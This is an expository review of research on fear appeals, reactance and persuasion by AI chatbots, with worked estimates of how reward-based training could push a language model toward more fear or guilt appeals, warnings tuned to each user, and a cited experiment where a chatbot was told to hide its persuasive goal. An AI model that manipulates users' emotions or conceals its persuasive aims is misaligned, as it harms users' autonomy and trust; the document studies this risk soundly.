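Whether training favours fear appeals depends partly on how well they work on people. Psychologists have pooled experiments on fear appeals in several meta-analyses. A meta-analysis puts the experiments' results on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The averages are mostly positive, but researchers still disagree about what they mean.

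### The largest review

Tannenbaum and colleagues screened 430 reports and kept 127, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment varied how much danger people saw in a message and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. When an experiment had several groups, the team compared the group that saw the most danger with a group that got no message or, if there wasn't one, with the group that saw the least danger.

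The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. In the 71 samples that measured fear, the messages raised it by d = 1.00.

But a message can frighten people without persuading them much. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled experiments on road safety messages and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. In the 27 driving samples Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average d for attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only 0.11, and its interval included zero.

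Results differ a great deal between experiments. I², the share of this variation that chance in sampling can't explain, is about 85%. In one sample of 72 women, those who saw the fear appeal were far more favourable to the HPV vaccine than the comparison group (d = 3.01). In another sample, of 112 people, a frightening advertisement about speeding moved intentions the wrong way by 0.65.

People's existing beliefs may explain some of this. In a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, included in the review, strong warnings about marijuana had an effect of −0.17 on users and −0.05 on non-users. Warnings about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, perhaps because nobody had an opinion about it yet.

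### Where the effect is larger

The review also gives separate averages for different messages and audiences:

| Message or audience | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
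| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Uses text | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 93 |
| Uses pictures or video | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 73 |
| Addresses university students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
| Addresses the general population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |

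Tannenbaum and colleagues treated a difference as real only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap. The differences for efficacy statements, one-time acts, and stressing both severity and susceptibility rather than neither narrowly meet that standard. The standard is strict, because two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little, so the gaps between text and pictures and between students and the general population may also be real. Language models mostly write text, which would be in their favour, but many of their readers would come from the general population, where the average effect was about half the overall figure.

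Each additional ten percentage points of women in the audience raised the effect by about 0.03. The samples were 66% female on average, so the expected effect for an audience that is half female would be about 0.24 instead of 0.29.

Most of these comparisons are between experiments, so they don't establish causes. Experiments that test messages recommending a one-time act such as vaccination may also involve different dangers and different people from those that test messages recommending regular exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues make the same point and call for experiments that vary these features directly.

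Some other differences are significant only under one statistical model. Tannenbaum's 2015 dissertation uses the same data as the article by Tannenbaum and colleagues, but first presents results from a fixed-effects model, which assumes that all the experiments estimate one true effect. Under this model, fear appeals worked better in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones, and better on people aged 18 to 22 than on anyone older or younger. Mentioning death made a message more effective if it recommended something that builds self-esteem, such as dieting, and less effective if it asked people to give up something that does, such as tanning. Under the random-effects model in the published article, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments, culture, age and mentions of death make no significant difference. The random-effects results are much easier to defend, because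 an I² of 85% means that most of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

### Does more fear persuade more?

Two old theories differ on how frightening a message should be. The linear model predicts that the more fear a message depicts, the more it persuades. The curvilinear model predicts that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls, because badly frightened people stop listening. An early source for this idea is a 1953 study by Janis and Feshbach. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they identified three defensive reactions: people avoid thinking about the danger, become aggressive toward whoever is warning them, or forget the message and play down the threat.

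An experiment with one strong and one weak message can't show which of these models is right, because a strong message could beat a weak one and still do worse than a moderate one. Testing them requires at least three levels of depicted fear, which only 21 of the 248 samples in the 2015 review had. In those samples, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderate ones (d = −0.05). Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that neither model is quite right, and that depicted fear probably helps up to a point, after which adding more makes no difference.

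If that is correct, optimizing for persuasion should not keep raising the level of fear. Under the formula for ideal training, the ratio between the probabilities of two messages with the same reward does not change. Suppose 8% of a model's messages are moderate warnings and 2% are graphic ones, and all of them earn 0.2 more than anything else. With β at 0.1, training would raise these shares to about 36% and 9%. Graphic warnings would become more common but would still make up one in five fear appeals. This assumes that the reward is accurate. A reward model that had learned from mild warnings that danger persuades might score graphic ones even higher, and training would then favor them.

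The evidence for a plateau is thin, though. The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so high fear could strengthen or weaken the effect by about as much as the average fear appeal achieves. Individual results varied even more. In a 1965 experiment by Leventhal and colleagues, the more frightening message did much worse than the moderate one among people who had already been vaccinated (d = −2.58, with 59 people). In a 1966 experiment by Chu, the more frightening message did much better (d = 1.06, with 225 people), even though this was in the low-efficacy group, where several theories would predict the most harm.

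A flat average could also hide a curve within each person. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites newer experiments that followed the same people at different levels of fear and found that persuasion did follow a curve. If some people are most open to persuasion when slightly worried and others when very worried, these curves could cancel out in comparisons between groups. A chatbot that received feedback during a conversation might then learn to make its warnings stronger for some users and milder for others.

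### Fear and efficacy

The extended parallel process model offers a different account, in which fear appeals fail when people doubt that they can deal with the danger, so they manage their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists avoiding the message, rejecting it and minimizing the threat as typical ways of managing fear.

In a weak version of this theory, fear appeals work less well without an efficacy statement, and in a strong version they backfire. The 2015 averages fit the weak version, since messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect, about half that of messages with one.

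Earlier meta-analyses were less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded better than weak ones and that behaviour changed most when strong fear came with high efficacy. But strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count defensiveness as an outcome, so this doesn't contradict their 2015 averages. A message can make many readers defensive and still raise the average intention to act.

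In 2007, de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit tested a rival theory, the stage model, which predicts that severity affects attitudes toward a recommendation, while susceptibility affects intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that severity affected all three in the 2007 data, while susceptibility affected only intentions and behaviour. The 2015 data showed a similar pattern for susceptibility, but the interval for attitudes was too wide (−0.51 to 1.47) to offer much support. De Hoog and colleagues also tested whether severity and susceptibility worked better when the message said that the recommended action was effective. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, the differences were small (d between 0.09 and 0.14) and not significant, which weighs against the view that fear works only in combination with efficacy.

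Peters and colleagues thought most of the experiments were unsuitable for answering this question. Their 2013 meta-analysis included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Such a study needs four groups, one for each combination of high or low threat with high or low efficacy. Only six studies qualified. The critics' finding that threats change behaviour only when efficacy is high rests on a significant interaction across those six studies. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, the overall effect of fear appeals on behaviour in that meta-analysis was 0.11, which was not significant.

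Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment on smoking is a good example of the pattern. The more threatening message raised intentions by 0.81 among the 278 people in the high-efficacy groups, but its effect was −0.01 among the 277 people in the low-efficacy groups. But the experiment could not have met the conditions that Peters and colleagues set, because it measured intentions instead of behaviour.

The two camps then argued in print for several years. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, summarized six meta-analyses and concluded that information about coping, especially about people's own ability to act, promotes protective action more than threatening information does. A year later, Tannenbaum and colleagues cited that paper as an example of "bold claims" that fear appeals are futile or dangerous, and replied that fear appeals "consistently work".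 In a later article, Kok and colleagues accused researchers of ignoring theory and insisted on the same kind of four-group experiment. White and Albarracín wrote one of the seven commentaries, and Malouff (2018) wrote another, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* Malouff said the critics' main premise was a lack of convincing experiments in which fear appeals change health behaviour without high self-efficacy, and he disputed their conclusion.

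The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimate the average effect of a frightening message, while Kok and colleagues ask how the threat affects people who feel unable to act. We can't learn the latter from the 154 samples without efficacy statements, because people who are told nothing about efficacy rely on what they already believe. Most drivers, for example, already know how to fasten a seat belt.

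The larger dataset is more convincing on whether fear appeals change behaviour at all. Tannenbaum's dissertation reports an average effect of 0.27 (0.13 to 0.42) across the 70 samples that measured behaviour, although the researchers often relied on what people said they had done. Six studies are very few, but they are the ones with the right design to show what fear does to people who feel helpless.

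### Which kind of efficacy statement helps

Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped statements that an action works with statements that the reader is able to do it, counting both as efficacy statements. Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two. They pooled 158 comparisons, many from the 2015 review, with 19,736 people in total. They left out attitudes and found an average effect of 0.31.

Messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people they were able to act made no significant difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). Messages that included both statements had no significant advantage either. So a message about flu shots would benefit more from saying that the shot lowers the risk of serious illness than from mentioning that people can get it at the pharmacy next to the school.

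This contradicts Ruiter and colleagues, who considered self-efficacy the more important kind. It also fits poorly with a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which covered many ways of making people aware of a risk, including fear appeals. As Bigsby and Albarracín report it, interventions that raised only people's confidence in the action had an effect of 0.38, while those that also raised their confidence in themselves had an effect of 0.98. The results may differ because a sentence such as "it's easy" seldom makes anyone feel more able. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the self-efficacy statements may have been too weak. They found only one study that varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so the question is still open.

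A smaller analysis included only the 19 comparisons in which researchers had deliberately varied the efficacy information inside a fear appeal. Frightening messages with positive efficacy information beat those without it by 0.79. That is more than twice the average effect of fear appeals, which suggests that a model trained on people's reactions would learn to say that its advice works. The figure probably exaggerates the benefit, since some of the weaker messages told readers that the action did not work. Every message was frightening, so the analysis doesn't show whether the same information would have worked just as well without the fear.

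A 2008 experiment by Nabi, Roskos-Ewoldsen and Carpentier did make that comparison. Men who felt they already knew a lot about the subject found a message with only efficacy information more persuasive than either a strong or a weak fear appeal. Women who felt equally knowledgeable reacted about the same to the frightening messages as to the efficacy-only message.

### Can fear appeals backfire?

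Tannenbaum and colleagues found no group of messages with a significantly negative average effect. Albarracín's claim that fear appeals don't backfire rests on this finding, but an average can be positive even if some individual effects are negative.

In Tannenbaum's dissertation, the fear appeal did significantly worse than the comparison in nine of the 154 samples without efficacy statements and three of the 94 with them. Chance could easily produce that difference, so there is little sign that leaving out an efficacy statement makes backfire more likely. But if fear appeals had no effect, chance alone would produce about six significant negative results in 248 samples. There were twelve, even though the average effect was positive, so at least some of the backfires were probably real.

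The nine failed appeals without efficacy statements were all tested in individualist countries. They all recommended a repeated behaviour, stressed severity without susceptibility, and addressed people who had already begun to change. Their topics included obesity, drunk driving, illegal downloading and internet addiction. Tannenbaum looked for these shared features after seeing the results, so they are better treated as ideas for new experiments than as rules.

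The true number of negative effects may be much larger, because small experiments can't detect most of them. The published figures allow a rough estimate. The samples averaged about 110 people, and at that size chance produces a variance in d of about 4/110, or 0.036. If this is the 15% of the variation that chance explains, the true effects have a variance of about 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. If they are also normally distributed around a mean of 0.29, about a quarter of them are below zero.

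The estimate relies on the I² of 85%, but Bigsby and Albarracín report only 23% for their own data, even though the two reviews share many experiments. The gap may be partly because they appear to have calculated I² from a model that already accounted for differences between experiments, which would make the remaining variation look smaller.

Effects differ by topic. Bigsby and Albarracín found average effects of 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.52 for messages about vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.10 for dental hygiene and 0.06 for the environment.

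A model can learn to use such differences because it sees the topic before it writes. Suppose half its prompts are about cancer screening, where fear appeals score 0.2 higher than other messages, and half are about recycling, where they score 0.2 lower. Averaged across the two topics, fear appeals have no advantage. If they start at 10% of messages on both topics and β is 0.1, ideal training raises them to 45% for cancer screening and lowers them to about 1.5% for recycling. Their overall share rises from 10% to 23%. A model could therefore drift toward fear appeals even if they backfire on some topics, as long as they work well enough on others.

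### From the averages to a model's reward

These results are hard to apply to persuasion training, mainly because the experiments compared fear appeals with a milder warning, a neutral message or no message, rather than with the best message a model could write. In Tannenbaum's fixed-effects results, fear appeals had their largest advantage over neutral messages, and their advantage over no message was no larger than their advantage over a mild warning. She had not expected this and suggests that the experiments may have differed in other ways.

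The experiments may also have made fear appeals look more effective than they are. Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that researchers, intentionally or not, wrote their frightening messages more persuasively than the comparison messages. A language model can write every kind of message equally fluently, which would remove that advantage.

Only 70 of the 248 samples measured behaviour, while 110 measured attitudes and 163 measured intentions (some measured more than one). This matters less than it might appear, because the average effects were similar, at 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. Both Tannenbaum and Bigsby, with their colleagues, also cite a 2013 study by O'Keefe, who examined 29 meta-analyses and found that the relative persuasiveness of different kinds of message does not depend on which of these outcomes researchers measure. These findings are evidence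 against the idea that rewarding a model for changing people's intentions would produce more fear appeals than rewarding it for changing their behaviour. They are weaker evidence about clicks or behaviour that has to last for years.

The experiments are also getting old. Tannenbaum and colleagues stopped searching for studies in February 2015, and Bigsby and Albarracín stopped in September 2019. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, 42 appeared between 2020 and 2024, too late to be included in either meta-analysis. People who lived through years of pandemic warnings may react differently to new warnings.

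Tannenbaum and colleagues suspect that a fear appeal works better when it comes from a respected public institution or a close friend than from a company selling something, but too few reports described the source for them to test this. Users might see a chatbot as either a friend or a salesman, which could decide whether its warnings persuade them.

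## How people resist frightening messages

A frightening message can persuade people on average and still put many off. Some readers get angry at being told what to do, some stop reading, and some are tired of warnings because they have seen too many. These reactions have different causes, and a reward that captures one may miss the others.

### Reactance

The best-studied form of resistance is reactance, in which a threat to people's freedom provokes anger and counter-arguing. Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews how researchers have since applied it to health campaigns.

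Suppose a teacher hasn't decided whether to get a flu shot, and a poster in the staff room reads "You must get vaccinated." She believes the choice is hers, so she sees the poster as a threat to her freedom to choose. She becomes annoyed and thinks of objections. Then she tries to restore that freedom, most directly by refusing the shot. If she would have got the shot without the poster, the message has had a boomerang effect.

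She can also restore her freedom indirectly. She may start to find skipping the shot more attractive, enjoy watching a colleague skip it, decide that the people behind the poster are fools, or deny that flu is dangerous. She may also exercise a related freedom. Reynolds-Tylus gives the example of someone who sees a warning about binge drinking and turns to marijuana or cigarettes. If the campaign measured only drinking, it might appear to have succeeded.

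Reactance depends on what people think they are free to do. A passenger who never considered smoking on a plane doesn't feel that a no-smoking sign takes away a freedom. The more important the freedom, the stronger the reaction should be. People who react most easily are also more likely to smoke and to take sexual risks, so health warnings often go to the people most likely to resist them.

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly. For years, researchers tended to assume it was at work whenever a message failed, which made the theory hard to test. In 2005, Dillard and Shen measured it in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. Participants read a message that posed either a high or a low threat to their freedom. They rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them, and wrote down their thoughts. Assistants then counted the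 negative thoughts.

Dillard and Shen then compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, counter-arguing alone, both with separate effects, and a single blend of the two. The blend fit the data best on both topics, with anger and counter-arguing contributing about equally. Rains reached the same conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people.

Bad grammar can irritate a reader without threatening their freedom, so researchers usually also ask whether people felt such a threat. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists the standard questions, which include whether the message "tried to make a decision for me".

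### How much reactance costs

Newer meta-analyses suggest that controlling language reliably provokes reactance but reduces persuasion only modestly. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that controlling language correlated with anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). Anger and negative thoughts in turn correlated negatively with persuasion (−0.23 and −0.18, respectively).

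These figures allow a rough estimate of how much controlling language reduces persuasion. If anger were the only route, multiplying 0.21 by −0.23 would give a correlation of about −0.05 between controlling language and persuasion, or a d of about −0.1. Counting negative thoughts as a second, separate route would bring d to about −0.16. The reduction would then be between about a third and just over half of the average benefit of a fear appeal. This estimate assumes that the correlations are causal, but anger may partly be a sign that someone already disagreed.

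*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 people and broadly confirmed reactance theory, though results varied a lot between studies. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that the link between reactance and lower persuasion was consistent but fairly weak. Messages with more threatening features did not provoke stronger reactions, so counting words such as "must" would be a poor way to predict how much a message annoys people.

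Reactance is also different from backfire. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) reports no meta-analytic evidence that such messages backfire.

### Avoidance, belittling and fatigue

Not everyone who ignores a warning feels bossed around. Here is how the undecided teacher might react for other reasons:

| Reaction | Usual cause | What the teacher might think |
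|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Pressure on a freedom | "Nobody decides that for me." |
| Defensive avoidance | A danger that seems to have no way out | "I'd rather not think about it." |
| Belittling the message | Either of the above | "They exaggerate this every year." |
| Message fatigue | Too many similar messages | "Not another flu poster." |

*Reactions to Threatening Health Messages* (2018) classifies people's reactions to warnings about indoor tanning. One is cognitive suppression, which means deliberately trying not to think about something. A sunbed user who does this may have no objection to the person who wrote the warning.

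Researchers don't all classify the forms of resistance in the same way. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* counts both defensive avoidance and reactance as ways of controlling fear rather than controlling the danger. *Examining the boomerang effect in promoting influenza vaccination* found that message fatigue, like a perceived threat to freedom, leads to reactance.

The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. Someone who avoids a warning out of helplessness may need an efficacy statement. Someone who resents being ordered about may need gentler wording, and someone who is tired of warnings may need fewer of them. Belittling is harder to interpret, because a reader who calls a warning exaggerated may be frightened or annoyed, or the warning may in fact be exaggerated.

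### What provokes reactance

Controlling words are the best-tested trigger of resistance. Experiments have compared phrases such as "you must", "it is impossible to deny" and "stop the denial" with softer versions that use "perhaps", "possibly" or "maybe". In a 2003 study by Grandpre and colleagues, adolescents who saw an implicit anti-tobacco message felt less inclined to smoke in future than those who saw an explicit one.

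Explicit messages are easier to understand, but they can also sound more like orders. Reynolds-Tylus describes this as a basic tension in health campaigns, which need to make their advice clear.

A second trigger is pressure on a valued habit. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of appeals to cut carbon emissions in Switzerland, cites a survey in which 81% of residents would pay more for local and seasonal food but only 40% would give up their car. If the theory is right, an appeal about cars should provoke more reactance than one about food, even with the same wording.

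People also resist when they see that someone is trying to persuade them. In a 2010 experiment by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, students watched either a drama or a non-narrative programme about teenage pregnancy. Those who watched the drama saw less intent to persuade. Students who saw more intent felt more reactance, and those who felt more reactance had weaker intentions to have safer sex, both immediately and two weeks later.

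It is less clear whether describing a danger provokes reactance by itself. Reynolds-Tylus cites a 2011 study by Shen in which fear appeals increased reactance. But *Message effects on psychological reactance* found no significant difference in reactance between loss-framed and gain-framed messages (r = −0.02, from 12 comparisons). Loss framing is similar to a fear appeal but not the same, so this result only suggests that people can read about bad consequences without feeling pressured.

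### Softening a warning

Here is a fear appeal about skin cancer in controlling language:

> Bad sunburns raise your risk of melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread to the brain and kill. Sunscreen lowers that risk. There is no excuse for skipping it. You must put it on every time you go out in the sun.

And here is one that leaves the reader more freedom:

> Bad sunburns raise your risk of melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread to the brain and kill. Sunscreen and long sleeves both lower that risk, so you could use whichever suits the day. The choice is yours.

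Both versions describe the same danger and say that the advice works. The second replaces "must" with "could", offers two ways to comply, and ends by reminding readers that they are free to decide.

Researchers call such a reminder a restoration postscript, and the evidence that it works is mixed. Miller and colleagues (2007) found that students felt less threat to their freedom when a message about exercise ended with one. Bessarabova and colleagues (2017) found that a postscript helped when a message about recycling was controlling but made no difference when it was mild. Quick and colleagues (2015) found no benefit in radio advertisements about organ donation. Their postscript had fewer than ten words, compared with more than fifty in some earlier work, so listeners may have missed it.

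Offering a choice of actions looks more promising, though fewer studies have tested it. In a 2015 experiment by Shen, students felt less reactance and less threat to their freedom when a skin cancer message recommended two actions instead of one. The difference was larger when the message used controlling language. A 2019 study by Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues listed five ways to save energy or water. People who could choose the ones that suited their lifestyle felt less threatened than people who had to do all five.

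Other ways of softening a message have had less consistent results. In 2015, Richards and Banas found that warning people that a message might annoy them reduced reactance, but a 2017 follow-up replicated the effect only with mild language. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* found that jokes in vaccine messages reduced reactance to the extent that people thought they were funny, but increased it through a different mechanism.

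### When the message comes from AI

Few experiments have studied reactance to messages that people know or suspect come from AI. None of the experiments below told some readers that an AI wrote a frightening text and told others that a person wrote the same text.

Knowing that a text comes from AI does not seem to provoke much resistance. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy messages that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

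People may also follow advice from AI less often because they find it less credible. In *Who do we follow online*, Li and Shi (2025) showed 810 people a social media post about weight management, credited to one of eight sources. People were 13 to 17 percentage points more likely to intend to follow advice from an identifiable source, such as a doctor or a friend, than from an AI chatbot or Wikipedia. Lower credibility explained part of the gap, and reactance explained none of it. However, participants showed little reactance overall, and the comparison combines chatbots with Wikipedia.

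Knowing what an AI is trying to do makes more difference than knowing that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. Some saw no notice, some saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and others saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label added little information, since 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot.

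The people who saw the instructions argued back more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier. Average anger stayed below 2 on a 7-point scale in every group. This is some evidence against the idea that anger and counter-arguing are inseparable. A developer who scanned conversations for angry replies could therefore miss much of the resistance.

Controlling language from a chatbot has the familiar effect. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring*, asked 158 Americans to imagine that they were about to go against good advice, for example by eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles: direct, polite, or with a slip of the tongue that let out a blunt opinion before taking it back. These are average ratings on a 7-point scale:

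| Chatbot's style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Slip of the tongue | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot did best, although some participants found it boring. The participants were role-playing, so none of them had to give up a real dinner.

The most relevant experiments on fear used pictures. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans in total. Participants saw a call for climate action, either alone or with an AI-generated image of a disaster such as a flooded city, and then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate.

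In the first experiment, realistic images raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by 1.05 points on a 7-point scale. Each additional point was associated with 0.43 more willingness, for a gain of about 0.45. But the images also raised the perceived threat to freedom by 0.83. Each point of perceived threat was associated with 0.54 more reactance, and each point of reactance with 0.70 less willingness, for a loss of about 0.31. This loss offset about two-thirds of the gain, and overall the realistic images did not significantly outperform the text alone.

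The call to action was the same with and without the image, so it seems a vivid picture of danger can provoke reactance even when the words stay the same. Cruder, more schematic images also raised emotions. They did not significantly raise the perceived threat to freedom in the first experiment, but they did in the second, though less than the realistic images.

In the third experiment, people who suspected that an unlabelled image was AI-generated, or were unsure, were less willing to make sacrifices (4.3 out of 7) than people who saw only text (4.8). They also trusted the sender less. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception as a motive separate from threats to freedom, and this concern may explain much of the result. But Bünzli and Eppler did not randomly assign suspicion, so people who are quick to suspect AI may have been less willing from the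 start. They did randomly assign an AI label, and people who saw the labelled image were not significantly less willing (4.6) than people who saw only text.

### Resistance the reward misses

The average effects in fear appeal experiments already include some resistance. If a warning annoys a participant and she rates the advice lower, her rating pulls the average down. A reward based on the same kind of rating would fall too, so subtracting reactance from the experimental averages to predict the effects of training would count it twice.

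Experiments miss people who would have left early, because participants have usually agreed to read to the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation with a chatbot, and they note that people in a real campaign could ignore it or leave sooner. Experiments are especially likely to miss defensive avoidance, since the people who most want to escape a warning are the least likely to answer questions about it.

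An invented example shows how much it could matter if people leave a conversation early. Suppose 60% of people finish a conversation with a frightening chatbot, and their opinions move by an average of 12 points. With a calmer chatbot, 90% finish, and their opinions move by an average of 9 points. If those who leave don't change their minds at all, the average change across everyone is 7.2 points for the frightening chatbot and 8.1 for the calmer one, so the calmer one is more persuasive overall despite having less effect on people who finish.

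If each point earns a reward of 0.1, β is 0.1 and fear appeals start at 10% of messages, ideal training on finishers alone would raise that share to 69%. With the same audience, ideal training that also counted the people who left would cut it from 10% to 4%.

Other drawbacks appear only after the reward is given. In the chatbot experiment, people who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A reward based on opinion change would have reflected their smaller shift in opinion but not their resentment of the sender.

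One more warning may do little harm by itself but add to people's fatigue, making them slightly less responsive to the next twenty. If developers score each message separately, with a new reader every time, the scores won't reflect this effect. A model could then earn high rewards for its warnings in training, but tire its audience after release by sending one every morning.

### Dropping the orders and keeping the fear

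Fear appeals may not become rarer even if the reward accurately reflects people's resistance to them. Suppose they make up 10% of a model's messages, half of them controlling and half gentle. Controlling appeals receive 0.1 less reward than an ordinary message because they annoy people, and gentle ones receive 0.2 more. With β at 0.1, ideal training would cut controlling appeals from 5% of all messages to about 1% and raise gentle ones from 5% to about 29%. The total share of fear appeals would triple, though complaints about controlling messages would probably fall.

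This wouldn't be hard for a model to learn. The chatbot in *Polite But Boring* used GPT-4o, which switched between direct and polite advice when its instructions changed. There is also some evidence that people prefer dramatic messages that don't sound controlling. In two experiments by Xu (2015), students watched advertisements against drunk driving and smoking. They judged dramatic advertisements with little controlling language the most effective, and dramatic ones with a lot of it made them angriest.

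The vivid disaster images provoked some reactance even though the wording was the same, which suggests that polite wording can't fully prevent it. Training might therefore favour milder warnings as well as politer ones. It could also favour warnings that don't look like attempts to persuade, such as a story about a neighbour who ended up in hospital.

Another way to reduce reactance is to mention how a person's choices affect other people. In a 2016 study by Gardner and Leshner, diabetes advice that mentioned the effect of a patient's choices on family and friends provoked less reactance than advice about the patient's own health. One line was a question about what lessons children and grandchildren were learning from the patient's food choices. That comes close to a guilt appeal, so a model could use fewer fear appeals after training but more guilt appeals, and a count of fear appeals alone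 would miss the increase.

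## Facts and fear in conversations with AI

Most fear appeal experiments compare fear with mild messages. A language model in conversation has better alternatives, including facts chosen to answer whatever the other person just wrote. The evidence so far favours facts, but none of the experiments below compares facts with fear directly.

### Eight ways to argue

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments, recruiting 76,977 British adults and testing 19 models on 707 political positions, including that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public places. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for up to ten turns (about nine minutes on average), and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in points between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

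They also gave the model one of eight sets of instructions at random:

| Strategy | What the model had to do | What the instructions mention about emotion or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | Prefer a logical case to emotional appeals |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | Validate the person's emotions |
| Storytelling | Tell a personal story about someone else | Include emotional details and end on positive change |
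| Norms | Show that other people agree | Nothing |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's own values | Nothing |
| Debate | Combine devices from parliamentary speeches | "Crisis" is one of 13 devices |
| Mega | Mix any of the above | All of the above |
| None | Be as persuasive as possible | Nothing |

The information strategy moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points, which is 27% more than the 8.34 points for a model told only to be persuasive. The second-best strategy moved opinions 1.37 points more than the plain instruction did. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, both popular among researchers who study persuasion between people, did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

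Because the strategies were assigned at random, we can be confident that the instructions to use information caused the extra persuasion. The experiment shows that facts were more persuasive than listening, stories, social norms and moral values, at least as these models used them. But no strategy told the model to frighten anyone, so the experiment did not directly compare fear with facts. A model told only to be persuasive could use fear, and it was more than two points less persuasive than one told to use facts, but the main analysis did not count how often it used fear.

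### Counting claims

To find out why some strategies worked better, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more. The correlation was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation is imprecise because it compares only eight strategies (its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99). The strategies also differed in ways other than their number of claims. For example, the information instructions also told the model to use analogies and answer common misconceptions, which might persuade people by themselves.

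But other comparisons also link information to persuasion. The two most persuasive models, GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, gained the most from the information instructions. Under those instructions, that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across every combination of model, training and instructions, and for 75% among commercial models.

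None of this means that facts replaced fear, because a message can contain both. Here are four invented arguments for building a flood wall in an invented town:

| | Few facts | Many facts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "A flood wall would be a sensible investment for the town." | "The wall would cost £8 million, take two years to build and cut insurance bills for 900 homes." |
| Frightening | "Without a wall, the next flood could drown people in their beds." | "The last flood rose two metres in an hour and killed three people in ground-floor bedrooms. Without a wall, 900 homes face the same risk." |

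Counting claims groups the two messages on the right together, although only one of them is a fear appeal. The topics in these experiments included terrorism, flooding, cyber attacks and the nuclear deterrent. A model told to lead with its most compelling evidence on terrorism will probably mention deaths. Information density and the number of fear appeals could therefore rise together, provided the fear appeals were full of facts. An experiment would need all four kinds of message to separate the effect of information density from that of fear appeals.

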